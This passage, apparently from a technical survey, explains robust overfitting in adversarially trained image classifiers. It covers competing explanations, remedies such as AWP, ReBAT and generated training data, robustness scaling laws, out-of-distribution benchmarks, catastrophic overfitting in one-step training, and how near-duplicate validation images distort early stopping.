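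Excluding large-loss examples just before the learning rate dropped did not prevent robust overfitting, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that only the hardest images cause it. Liu and colleagues also found that a random selection of images is enough to cause overfitting. Images of middling difficulty probably contribute too. Calculating Liu and colleagues' difficulty score for the images that Yu and colleagues found harmful would test this directly.

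These two studies propose opposite remedies. Yu and colleagues raise the loss of small-loss examples so that the network can't fit them closely. In one version, they multiply each small loss until it reaches 1.5. Robust accuracy under PGD was 56.9% at both the best and the last checkpoint, compared with a best of 52.3% for plain training. Under AutoAttack, however, the best checkpoint scored 28.1%, about 20 points below plain training, so almost all of the apparent success came from testing with PGD. A second version, which shifts the network's weights to raise the loss on these examples, remained robust under AutoAttack, scoring 50.7% at the best checkpoint and 50.3% at the last.

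Liu and colleagues give hard examples less influence by weighting each image by the probability that the model assigns to its correct class under attack. They tested this with a 34-layer Wide ResNet and a fast form of adversarial training that reuses attacks from earlier epochs. Robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 46.2%. Softened labels based on the model's past predictions raised it much further, to 51.2%.

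Liu and colleagues also cite as evidence an earlier method that gave hard examples more weight and failed against stronger attacks. But one version of Yu and colleagues' remedy multiplies the losses of small-loss examples to give them more weight, and it also failed against stronger attacks. Both failures may come from multiplying the losses of selected examples, whether those examples are hard or easy.

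### The learning-rate cut and non-robust features

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as a game between the attack and the trainer. At a high learning rate, the two are roughly balanced, and robust accuracy on the training images levels off. After the learning rate is cut, the trainer can adjust the weights more finely and fit attacked images that it could not fit before.

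In this explanation, the network memorises non-robust features. These are patterns that help to identify a class in ordinary images but that an attacker can reverse within the allowed limit. Wang and colleagues explain the harm in steps, which are easiest to follow with cats and dogs:

1. Before the cut, the attack adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training image of a cat, and the network answers "dog".
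2. After the cut, the network memorises this attacked image as a cat.
3. The network now partly associates the dog-like pattern with the answer "cat".
4. An attacker with a new photograph of a dog can add more of the dog-like pattern and get the answer "cat". Previously, the attacker would have needed a pattern from another class.

To test for memorisation, Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a cut in the learning rate, checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. With a cut, they classified most of them correctly. Wang and colleagues also moved the cut to different epochs, and robust overfitting followed each time. Larger cuts made it worse, and in a run without a cut it had not appeared by the end of training.

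The steps above also imply that if attacks make the network misclassify many training cats as dogs before the cut, they should make it misclassify more test dogs as cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these opposite errors increased steadily after the cut but stayed close to zero without one. This is strong evidence for memorised features, but it does not rule out label noise. An attacked cat that resembles a dog but keeps the label "cat" has a noisy label, and a network that memorises it could make the same errors. The two explanations may largely describe the same process, one in terms of labels and the other in terms of features.

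Their remedies either restrain the trainer or strengthen the attack. ReBAT ("rebalanced adversarial training") cuts the learning rate by less and penalises differences between the network's predictions and those of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's own. It ended training at 51.2%, about nine points above plain training. ReBAT++ also strengthens the training attack after the cut.

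### Sharpness, weight perturbation and weight averaging

A cut in the learning rate also lets the weights settle where the loss curves more sharply. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, and its largest eigenvalue measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In the simplest case, with one weight *w* and loss λ*w*²/2, the curvature is λ, and a step with learning rate α multiplies *w* by (1 − αλ). If λ exceeds 2/α, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training can't settle there.

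Training usually adds momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the largest curvature at which training can settle rises to 3.8/α, which is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, measured the largest eigenvalues at every epoch of adversarial training. Between the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and the second at epoch 150, these eigenvalues grew about fourfold and the random variation of the gradients between batches roughly doubled, while robust accuracy on the test images fell. In ordinary training, the eigenvalues and the gradient variation both dropped almost to zero after the second cut.

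Xu and Zhang connect these measurements to accuracy through an upper bound on the robust loss on new data. One term of the bound is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2$$

where λᵢ is the curvature in direction *i* and σᵢ² is the variance of the weights in that direction as training jitters around a minimum. Immediately after a cut, smaller steps mean less jitter, so the term falls, just as test accuracy jumps. The term then rises again as curvature and gradient noise grow, while test accuracy declines.

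This match in timing doesn't show which change causes the other. A network that memorises difficult images may become sharper as a result. Xu and Zhang also estimated at most 20 of the millions of directions. In addition, a term in an upper bound can rise without the true loss rising. Still, sharpness appears to track the gap between training and test accuracy. When Dong, Xu and colleagues compared four measures of a network's complexity across models with true and random labels, only the flatness of the loss around the weights was a fairly reliable indicator of the gap.

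Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, targets sharpness directly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This penalises sharp minima, because the loss rises steeply near them. Xu and Zhang found that AWP limited the growth of both curvature and gradient noise. But it also kept the training loss high, so its success could come from flatter minima or from less memorisation.

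Weight averaging takes less computation. The program keeps a separate running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network at the end. Wang and colleagues compared these remedies in a single setup and selected the best checkpoints on validation images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | Clean accuracy, last checkpoint |
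|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.5 | 42.3 | 84.7 |
| Weight averaging | 49.9 | 43.8 | 84.9 |
| Weight averaging and softened labels | 49.8 | 49.4 | 84.5 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.1 | 49.1 | 82.6 |
| AWP | 50.1 | 49.9 | 80.6 |
| ReBAT | 51.1 | 51.2 | 81.9 |
| ReBAT++ | 51.5 | 51.4 | 78.9 |

Weight averaging alone improved the best checkpoint but did not stop the later fall in robust accuracy, since an average of overfitted networks is overfitted too. In Dong, Liu and Shang's runs, softened labels alone, with Chen and colleagues' settings, ended at 46.3% robust accuracy. Combining the two methods ended higher than either, at 49.4%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. AWP and the two forms of ReBAT were at least as robust as the combination but misclassified more unaltered images.

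All the remedies except weight averaging alone finished between 49% and 52%, although they were based on different theories of the cause. A remedy's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it. The successful remedies all make it harder for the network to fit attacked training images closely.

These methods also make the choice of checkpoint less important. With ReBAT, an engineer could keep the last checkpoint and lose almost no robust accuracy. But engineers still need independent validation data to choose the strength of the penalties, the softness of the labels and the size of the learning-rate cut.

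### Algorithmic stability and training without a cut

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the finished model. A stable algorithm therefore performs similarly on training data and new data. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) explains why attacks make training less stable. A tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation the attack produces, which makes the gradient jump. The largest possible jump is proportional to the attack limit ε.

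If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, in the weights, they prove that the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is at most

$$\Big(2LL_z\epsilon+\frac{2L^2}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and αₜ is the learning rate at step *t* of *T*. *L* limits how quickly the loss changes with the weights, and $L_z$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the input. When there is no attack, ε is zero and the bound shrinks as the training set grows. An attack adds a term containing ε that more examples don't shrink and that grows with every step.

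Under the formula, the gap can grow at any learning rate, so overfitting should not require a learning-rate cut, and experiments confirm this. Dong, Liu and Shang trained Wide ResNets at a fixed learning rate for more than 1,000 epochs. In a fairly large network, robust test error fell, rose and eventually fell again. In a medium-sized one it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues had also seen robust error rise before the first cut.

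Wang and colleagues saw no overfitting without a learning rate cut, but their main experiments ran for 200 epochs, and a longer run might have overfitted too. Differences in the network and the learning rate could also explain the disagreement. A cut clearly causes robust overfitting to start quickly, but overfitting can happen without one.

The late second fall in error also complicates Rice and colleagues' view that robust overfitting is separate from double descent. Dong, Liu and Shang regard robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent that takes far longer than a normal training run. Training for 1,000 epochs has little practical use so far, because it is five times the usual length and early stopping takes much less compute.

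Stability does not explain the timing of robust overfitting well. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, each step adds only a tenth as much to the bound, yet this is when test accuracy usually starts to fall. The bound also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. And because it is only an upper limit on the gap, it does not predict that test accuracy will fall. Xiao and colleagues show that early stopping, weight averaging and a learning rate that rises and falls all improve stability in theory. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, however, weight averaging raised final robust accuracy by only 1.5 points.

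### Attacked images as changing training data

The training program generates new attacks in every epoch, so the network trains on different images at epoch 150 than at epoch 50. If less of what it learns from the later images applies to new photographs, test accuracy can fall even if the training algorithm is not at fault.

Dong, Liu and Shang's experiment supports part of this idea. A network overfitted in ordinary training on the saved attacked images, even though the images didn't change in response to its weights, so a fixed set of attacked data can be enough to cause overfitting. But the experiment doesn't show that the data become worse during training. To test that, researchers would have to save attacked images from successive checkpoints of one run, train a new network on each set and compare the results.

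Wang and colleagues found that the data and the learning rate act together to cause robust overfitting. They added non-robust features of different strengths to the original images, then ran adversarial training on the modified images. Stronger features led to a larger fall in robust test accuracy when the learning rate dropped, but did much less harm when the learning rate stayed constant.

This explanation suggests changing either the attacks or their labels. In 2019, Balaji and colleagues changed the attacks by giving each training image its own limit. When Liu and colleagues ran this method, hard images received smaller limits, and limit size correlated strongly with difficulty (0.88). Dong, Liu and Shang kept the attack but softened the labels, which cut the fall in robust accuracy from 5.9 points to about 0.3. Much of the overfitting therefore seems to come from combining attacked images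 with one-hot labels, although softer labels could also help by making memorisation harder in general.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

In a revision of their paper that cites work from 2026, Xu and Zhang still find no satisfactory account of the mechanism behind robust overfitting. They note that recent theoretical bounds, including some from 2025 and 2026, usually describe a single finished model rather than how robustness changes during training. The evidence for late memorisation is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

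Varying the strength of the training attack is one way to test explanations of robust overfitting. If label noise or instability alone caused it, stronger attacks should always make it worse. If it also requires the network to memorise the attacked images, it should become milder once the attack is too strong for the network to memorise them. Wang and colleagues varied the attack limit from 0 to 20/255 and found that overfitting was worst at around 10/255. Yu and colleagues stopped at 10/255, so they could not have seen the decline. Liu and colleagues' theory is consistent with the decline because its results for deep networks apply only when the network has fitted the attacked training images well.

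Wang and colleagues compared runs with and without a cut in the learning rate, but the runs without a cut did not overfit. Checking for mirrored errors in long runs at a fixed rate would be more informative, because those runs do overfit. If memorised non-robust features are the general cause of robust overfitting, attacks should produce mirrored errors there too. If they don't, the features may explain only the rapid overfitting that follows a cut.

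AWP reduces both sharpness and how closely the network fits its training data, so results with AWP can't establish whether sharpness is a cause of robust overfitting or a symptom. A better experiment would compare two networks with the same loss on attacked training images, one in a sharp minimum and one in a flat one. If the flatter network were clearly more robust on new images, sharpness would matter in its own right.

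## Models trained on generated images, tested on new images and new attacks

The remedies in the previous section change the loss, the labels or the weights to stop a network from fitting its attacked training images so closely. A much larger training set does this more directly, because a network that sees each image only a few times is unlikely to memorise it. Rice and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2020, when 500,000 extra images gave the only large gain over early stopping. Few datasets have millions of spare labelled photographs, so researchers now generate the images instead.

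### Images that the network rarely sees twice

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. If the engineer specifies a class, that class becomes the image's label. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model can learn from the same 50,000 training photographs as the classifier, so the method needs no new photographs.

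In a standard 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the network sees every training image 200 times, each time under a new attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for training with up to 50 million generated images. An epoch presumably still means 50,000 images, as in ordinary CIFAR-10 training. If so, the network views 120 million images over 2,400 epochs, counting repeats, and sees each of 20 million generated images at most six times.

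The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255. All the networks are Wide ResNets.

| Generated images | Layers in network | Epochs | Views per image, at most | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 200 | 200 | 84.6 | 55.3 |
| 1 million | 28 | 400 | 20 | 91.1 | 63.4 |
| 1 million | 28 | 800 | 40 | 91.4 | 64.0 |
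| 20 million | 28 | 2,400 | 6 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 50 million | 70 | 2,000 | 2 | 93.3 | 70.7 |

The runs with generated images follow a recipe that Wang, Pang and colleagues published in 2023. Such recipes usually mix some of the original photographs into each batch. If a fifth of the images were originals, the network in the 20-million run would train on each original 480 times and each generated image about five times. It could still memorise the originals, but four fifths of its training would be on images that are rarely repeated.

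The table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images, because the last network is far larger than the others and the longest run has 12 times as many epochs as the shortest. RobustBench's public leaderboard allows some closer comparisons. A 70-layer Wide ResNet from 2020, trained without extra data, has a robust accuracy of 57.1%. The same type of network reached 70.7% with 50 million generated images, although other parts of the training method had also improved by then.

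The leaderboard also has results for an 18-layer network very similar to the one in the previous section, where the successful remedies finished between 49% and 52%. The leaderboard network has a robust accuracy of 56.7% with one million generated images and 58.5% with 100 million. Generated data therefore appears to add more than any of those remedies. But using a hundred times as many images added less than two points, perhaps because the network is too small to make use of them.

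Image quality matters as well as quantity. A 28-layer network trained with 100 million images from an early diffusion model reached a robust accuracy of 63.4%. Huang and colleagues list the same score for one million images from a newer diffusion model. The two recipes differ in other ways, but better images seem able to replace many more worse ones.

Generated images can also leak information about the validation set into the training set. A diffusion model may reproduce features of the photographs it learned from, and those photographs may include images that engineers later use for validation. To prevent this leak, engineers have to set the validation images aside before training the diffusion model, not just before training the classifier.

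### How much of the late fall remains

Without generated images, the 18-layer network's robust accuracy fell by five or six points late in training. But with one million generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points.

The table gives only one score per run, so this comparison doesn't show the size of any remaining drop in robust accuracy. If that score comes from a selected checkpoint, robust accuracy may still have dropped somewhat by the end of training. Comparing the best and last checkpoints for each amount of generated data would measure the drop directly.

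Some indirect evidence suggests that little of the fall is left. Huang and colleagues compare two methods that other researchers designed for training where robust overfitting is a problem. One method, IKL, which changes the loss, raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points without generated images but by only 0.4 points with 20 million of them, as one would expect if the images had already prevented most of the overfitting. But gains also tend to shrink as accuracy rises, and the other method, ADR, made no difference to robust accuracy even without generated images.

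When the network sees every image only once, it can't overfit by memorising. The training program computes the loss on each image before the network has learned anything from it, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new images from the same generator. The network can still learn peculiarities of the generator that real photographs lack. Hu and colleagues observed in 2024 that generated images are also easier to classify than real ones. A generated validation set would probably overstate robust accuracy, so the validation images have to be real photographs.

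### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

If generated images are almost unlimited, more images and larger networks might solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how far this approach could go in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data.

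The experiments used eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights. Their training sets contained 5 million to 100 million generated images, and the networks trained on each image once, with rare exceptions. The images came from seven generators of very different quality, five of which were the same diffusion model run with different numbers of noise-removal steps.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in generated and real images. An FID of zero means the statistics of those features match exactly. The worst generator had an FID of 35.5 and the best had 1.65.

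In slightly simplified notation, their formula for the loss of a trained model is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{d}$$

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images and *F* is their FID. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third term depends only on image quality, so enlarging the network or the training set doesn't reduce it.

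The fitted laws also show how to divide a computing budget between network size and number of training images, with more images recommended when their quality is higher. With ten times as much computing power, an engineer using the worst images should make the network about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as many images. With images from one of the best generators, the network should be 3.6 times as large and the training set 2.7 times as large.

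Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to design more efficient models. One beat the previous record on CIFAR-10 with 20% less training computation. Their best model, trained on 300 million generated images, raised the record by about three points to 74%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024, while the record model used a little over 10²¹. Because the prediction extends the fitted curve to almost a billion times more computation, the true ceiling could easily be several points higher or lower. The accuracies used to fit the curve also come from a 40-step PGD attack, which typically gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack.

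To find out why there might be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. From the answers, they estimated that people would also classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly. In the rest, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. For instance, one attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to many participants.

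The study was small, so the figure of 90% for people is also rough. If it is about right, the record model, which is 26 points below a perfect score, is only about 16 points below human performance. The result also extends Dong, Liu and Shang's argument about label noise from training images to test images, since a model that disagrees with an outdated label may not be making a mistake.

Extra data may help even less against attackers who can change images visibly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues compared 36 vision models in that setting and found that ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by only about three percentage points (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, 2025).

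### The best scores in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' model still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a limit of 8/255, with 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. The early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues has 53.4% robust accuracy, and a model trained without attacks has 0.0% robust accuracy and 94.8% clean accuracy.

Even an AutoAttack score is provisional, as the second-place model shows. It is the leading model with an added operation, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The modified model scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but an attack that accounts for the added operation reduced this to 73.1%, slightly below the original model. Another entry on the leaderboard dropped from 71.3% to 64.2% under an additional attack. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest robust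 accuracy from any accepted evaluation, which guards against such overestimates.

Scores on ImageNet are lower, even though researchers normally use a smaller attack limit of 4/255. Huang and colleagues' best network scored 56.4% under AutoAttack, with 76.3% clean accuracy. They started from a network that had already learned general visual features and trained it with four million generated images. They also added a penalty that pulls the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards those a diffusion model computes for the original. The same network scored 54.3% without the penalty and 49.4% with neither the penalty nor the generated images.

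Huang and colleagues tested only medium-sized networks on ImageNet, so larger ones may do better. Their result is still a large improvement on that of Rice and colleagues, whose best ImageNet checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 37.3% under the weaker PGD attack.

### Robust accuracy on images from elsewhere

All these scores come from test images that closely resemble the training photographs. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked robust models on images that differ from the training data, called "out-of-distribution" (OOD) images. Images from the original test set are called "in-distribution".

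The benchmark tests a collection of 706 models under two kinds of change. It contains 23 dataset shifts, which change the images but keep the same attack. It also contains threat shifts, which keep the same images but use an attack that the model did not face in training. There are six of these unseen attacks for each training attack.

Nineteen of the dataset shifts apply to models trained on CIFAR-10. Four are "natural" shifts, meaning other collections of images with the same classes:

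- CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets, whose creators tried to repeat the way in which CIFAR-10 was made;
- CINIC supplies small versions of images from ImageNet;
- CIFAR10-R contains artistic renditions, such as drawings.

The other fifteen are corruptions of the original test images, such as random noise, blur, fog, snow, contrast changes and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. With the original test set, this makes 80 sets of images for every model. Adding the six unseen attacks gives 86 evaluations per model and about 60,700 in total. Running AutoAttack that many times would have taken too much computation, so Li and colleagues used an attack that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

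For CIFAR-10 models trained with a limit of 8/255, dataset shift lowered robust accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. The average loss was 38 points on artistic renditions, 32 after changes in contrast and 30 in fog, but 8 or 9 under two types of random noise. Models trained on ImageNet lost 27 points on average.

The next table compares Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model with the best CIFAR-10 model in the published benchmark, the 70-layer network trained with 50 million generated images. The shifted scores give natural shifts and corruptions equal weight. All figures are percentages.

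| Model | Clean accuracy, original images | Clean accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million generated images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.3 | 66.4 | 53.5 | 32.0 |

Robust accuracy fell by 26.3 points for the first model, from 70.7% to 44.4%, and by 21.5 points for the second. An attacker could therefore fool the first model on more than half of images like these. These drops are part of the gap between test accuracy and accuracy in use, not robust overfitting, since neither model had trained much, if at all, past its best checkpoint.

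### Predicting the shifted score

The losses are large but fairly regular. When Li and colleagues plotted robust accuracy on shifted images against robust accuracy on the original test images, the models lay close to a straight line for many of the shifts. In the first version of their paper, the fitted lines for CIFAR-10 were

$$\text{natural shifts: } 0.64\,r - 6.30 \qquad\qquad \text{corruptions: } 0.79\,r - 4.16$$

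where *r* is a model's robust accuracy on the original test set in per cent. For the best model, *r* is 70.7. The first line predicts 0.64 × 70.7 − 6.30 = 38.9% on natural shifts, and the second predicts 0.79 × 70.7 − 4.16 = 51.7% on corruptions. The average of the two is 45.3%, compared with a measured value of 44.4%.

| Model | Original images | Predicted, natural shifts | Predicted, corruptions | Average prediction | Measured |
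|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million generated images | 70.7 | 38.9 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| Rice and colleagues | 53.5 | 27.9 | 38.1 | 33.0 | 32.0 |

Both predictions are about one point too high. Li and colleagues probably included these two well-known models when fitting the lines, so the predictions are not a strict test. Still, the lines predict the 12-point difference between the models' shifted scores almost exactly, even though one model trained on 50,000 photographs and the other on 50 million generated images.

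In-distribution scores therefore rank models well. The average of the two lines has a slope of about 0.7, so a model that is ten points more robust on the original test set is typically about seven points more robust on shifted images. But the scores greatly overstate the robustness users can expect. Even for a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original images, the average line predicts only 66% on shifted ones.

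Li and colleagues observe that the most robust models lose the most points, and they describe this as diminishing returns. But stronger models lose more points mainly because they start with higher robust accuracy. Under dataset shift, the stronger of the two models above kept a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 60% for Rice and colleagues' model.

Effective robustness is a model's measured score minus the score that the line predicts. It is positive if a model does better on shifted images than its ordinary score suggests. By the rough calculation above, it is −0.9 points for the model trained on generated images and −1.0 for Rice and colleagues' model. Generated data moved the first model a long way up the line but not above it. Li and colleagues found that most other techniques, including larger networks, newer designs and more varied training images, also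 added little or no effective robustness.

The ranking is less reliable for models with similar scores. Two models scored 67.7% and 66.2% on the original images but 42.4% and 42.7% on shifted ones, so their order reversed. One outlier, trained with a method called HAT, scored 60.9% on the original images, but Gaussian noise lowered its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average of nine. An engineer who expects noisy images would have to test for this separately.

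Adversarial training makes the ranking of models by clean accuracy more reliable. R² measures how much of the variation between models a straight line explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Between clean accuracy on original images and on images with Gaussian or shot noise, R² was close to zero for ordinarily trained models and about 0.8 for adversarially trained ones. Noise affects ordinary models very unevenly, while adversarial training makes most models more resistant to it.

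Croce and colleagues had already seen a linear relationship when they introduced RobustBench, but according to the OODRobustBench website, that result covered only three shifts and 39 models of two related designs. OODRobustBench is larger, so it gives much stronger evidence that the pattern will hold for a new model of a familiar type.

These results give some support to using ordinary validation images to choose a model, even if it will later be used on different images. But they compare finished models, not checkpoints from one training run. To find out whether early stopping also picks the best checkpoint for shifted images, researchers would have to attack every checkpoint of a run on both ordinary and shifted images.

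### Attacks that the model did not face in training

The six unseen attacks test a different assumption, that robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. For CIFAR-10 models trained with a limit of 8/255, one attack raises that limit to 12/255 and another uses an ℓ2 limit. Two more limit how different the altered image would look to a person, as estimated by a neural network. The fifth changes the image's colours, and the sixth slightly bends its shapes.

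The average robust accuracy under these attacks was 35.8% for the model trained on 50 million generated images and 27.8% for Rice and colleagues' model. The first model was still ahead, but by eight points instead of 17.

The ordinary score predicts the new one better for some types of attack than for others. Li and colleagues give the following R² values in the first version of their paper.

| Unseen attack | R² |
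|---|---|
| Larger ℓ∞ limit | 0.98 |
| Changes in colour | 0.83 |
| ℓ2 limit | 0.74 |
| First perceptual limit (PPGD) | 0.29 |
| Bent shapes | 0.10 |
| Second perceptual limit (LPA) | 0.02 |

A model that ranks high at 8/255 will almost certainly rank high at 12/255, but its rank is almost no help in predicting how well it resists attacks that bend shapes.

In 2020, Pang and colleagues trained a model with hypersphere embedding, a method that limits the scale of the network's features and weights. The model ranked 70th by ordinary robust accuracy, with 53.8%, but its robust accuracy was still 46.2% under the unseen attacks. It rose to third place when Li and colleagues averaged the results for dataset shift and threat shift. Its robust accuracy on shifted images was an unremarkable 32.4%, so its advantage came entirely from the unseen attacks.

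This advantage may be real, or some of the attacks may work badly on this type of network. Croce and Hein showed that rescaling a model's scores can be enough to make PGD fail. Attacks designed for this model would help determine which explanation is right.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Testing with a different attack can expose a much worse failure in one-step training, called catastrophic overfitting. One-step training is several times faster than PGD training and can work well for many epochs. When it fails, accuracy under PGD drops almost to zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even rises.

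The one-step attack always moves pixels by the full limit in the direction the gradient indicates at the original image. This finds a point with high loss if the loss keeps rising in that direction, as it roughly does in a healthy model. But training lowers the loss only at the points the attack reaches, so the network's output can curve in a way that makes the answer correct at the original image and at the limit but wrong in between.

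Suppose a positive score means that the model is correct. The table follows one image along the direction of the attack, with invented numbers.

| Size of the change, in 255ths | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the collapse | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Score after the collapse | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Before the collapse, the score is lowest at the limit of 8, which is where the one-step attack lands. After the collapse, the one-step attack still jumps to 8, where the score is now 2.5, so the model appears more confident under attack than without it. An attack that moves by 2 at a time and recomputes the gradient after each step reaches 4, where the model is wrong.

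If an engineer validates this model with the same one-step attack used in training, the validation score will be high and may peak after the collapse. Early stopping would then select a model with almost no robustness. New validation images would not help, however independent they are, because the network has learned to defeat the attack and not merely memorised the images. The engineer needs a different attack, and a short PGD run is normally enough to reveal the problem.

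Running PGD on the training images would expose the collapse but not robust overfitting. Running it on independent validation images detects both.

Researchers have found ways to keep one-step training from collapsing. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter started the attack from a random point and stopped training if PGD accuracy on a batch of training images suddenly dropped. That year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps the gradient similar across the allowed range of changes, so that a single step still approximates the worst case well. On the RobustBench leaderboard, their 18-layer networks have robust accuracies of 43.2% and 43.9%. A similar network trained with PGD scores about four points higher if training stops at its best checkpoint, and slightly lower if training continues to the end.

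## How correlation between training and validation data hides overfitting

Copies or near copies of training images in the validation set can mislead early stopping. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy rises on the copies and falls on the other validation images. The validation score averages the two, so it can hide the drop.

### A score that mixes two curves

Suppose that a share *q* of the validation images have near copies in the training set, and that the network does as well on them as on the training images themselves. Let *H* be its robust accuracy on held-out images and *T* its robust accuracy on training images. The measured validation accuracy *V* is then

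$$V=(1-q)\,H+q\,T=H+q\,(T-H)$$

The last form shows that the score is too high by *q* times the gap between training and held-out accuracy. Robust overfitting widens this gap, so the score is most inflated for the most overfitted checkpoints.

The illustration below uses values of *H* from Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, where it fell from 56.8% at the best checkpoint to 48.6% at the end of training. The values of *T* are hypothetical, rising from 60% to 90% over the same period.

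| Share of near copies | Validation score at best checkpoint (%) | Validation score at end (%) | Checkpoint that early stopping keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 48.6 | Best |
| 10% | 57.1 | 52.7 | Best |
| 20% | 57.4 | 56.9 | Best |
| 30% | 57.8 | 61.0 | Last |
| 50% | 58.4 | 69.3 | Last |

The validation score rises if the gain on the copies outweighs the loss on the other images:

$$30\,q > 8.2\,(1-q)$$

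This holds when *q* is above 8.2/38.2, or about 21%. If 30% of the validation images are near copies, validation robust accuracy rises from 57.8% to 61.0%, so an engineer keeps the last checkpoint. Its robust accuracy on new images is only 48.6%, eight points lower than an earlier checkpoint's from the same run. A test set from the same random split would contain about the same share of copies, so robust accuracy on it would also be about 61%.

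A smaller leak can still delay the stopping point. Suppose the run also saved a checkpoint between these two, with a robust accuracy of 55.8% on held-out images and 75% on training images. If 10% of the validation images are near copies of training images, this checkpoint's validation score is 57.7%, the highest of the three. Early stopping therefore keeps it and loses one point of robust accuracy.

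The same leak does less harm in ordinary training, where held-out accuracy usually keeps improving slowly. Suppose it rises from 94% to 95% while training accuracy rises from 97% to 100%. If 30% of the validation examples are near copies of training examples, the validation score rises from 94.9% to 96.5%. The final score is 1.5 points too high, but the last checkpoint is still the right one to keep.

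Leakage can also make the remedies for robust overfitting look useless. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, robust accuracy at the end of training was 51.2% with ReBAT and 42.3% with plain PGD training. ReBAT makes the training images harder to fit. If training accuracy were 60% with ReBAT and 90% without it, a validation set with 30% near copies of training images would give ReBAT 53.8% and plain training 56.6%, and the engineer would choose the worse method.

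The threshold of 21% depends on the assumed training accuracy. If *T* rose only from 60% to 75%, near copies would have to make up 35% of the validation set to hide the fall. The calculation also assumes that near copies behave exactly like training images. Exact copies with the same label do, because attacking one is the same as attacking the training image. But neighbouring video frames differ slightly, so memorising one may help only partly with the other. If robust accuracy on the near copies is always halfway between *H* and *T*, the threshold doubles to 43%.

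### Correlation within the validation set

Validation images can also resemble one another. This makes the score noisier but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. Suppose *n* images come in groups of *m*, and the results for two images from the same group have a correlation of *r*. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative:

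$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

For 1,000 video frames in 20 clips of 50, with *r* = 0.5, the effective size is 1,000/25.5, or about 39. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 independent images when accuracy is near 50%. For 39 images, it is 8 points, about as large as the fall in robust accuracy in Rice and colleagues' run.

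Adding frames from the same clips hardly helps. Ten times as many frames from the same 20 clips would raise the effective size only from 39 to 40. If the 1,000 frames instead came from 100 clips, with 10 frames from each, the effective size would be about 180.

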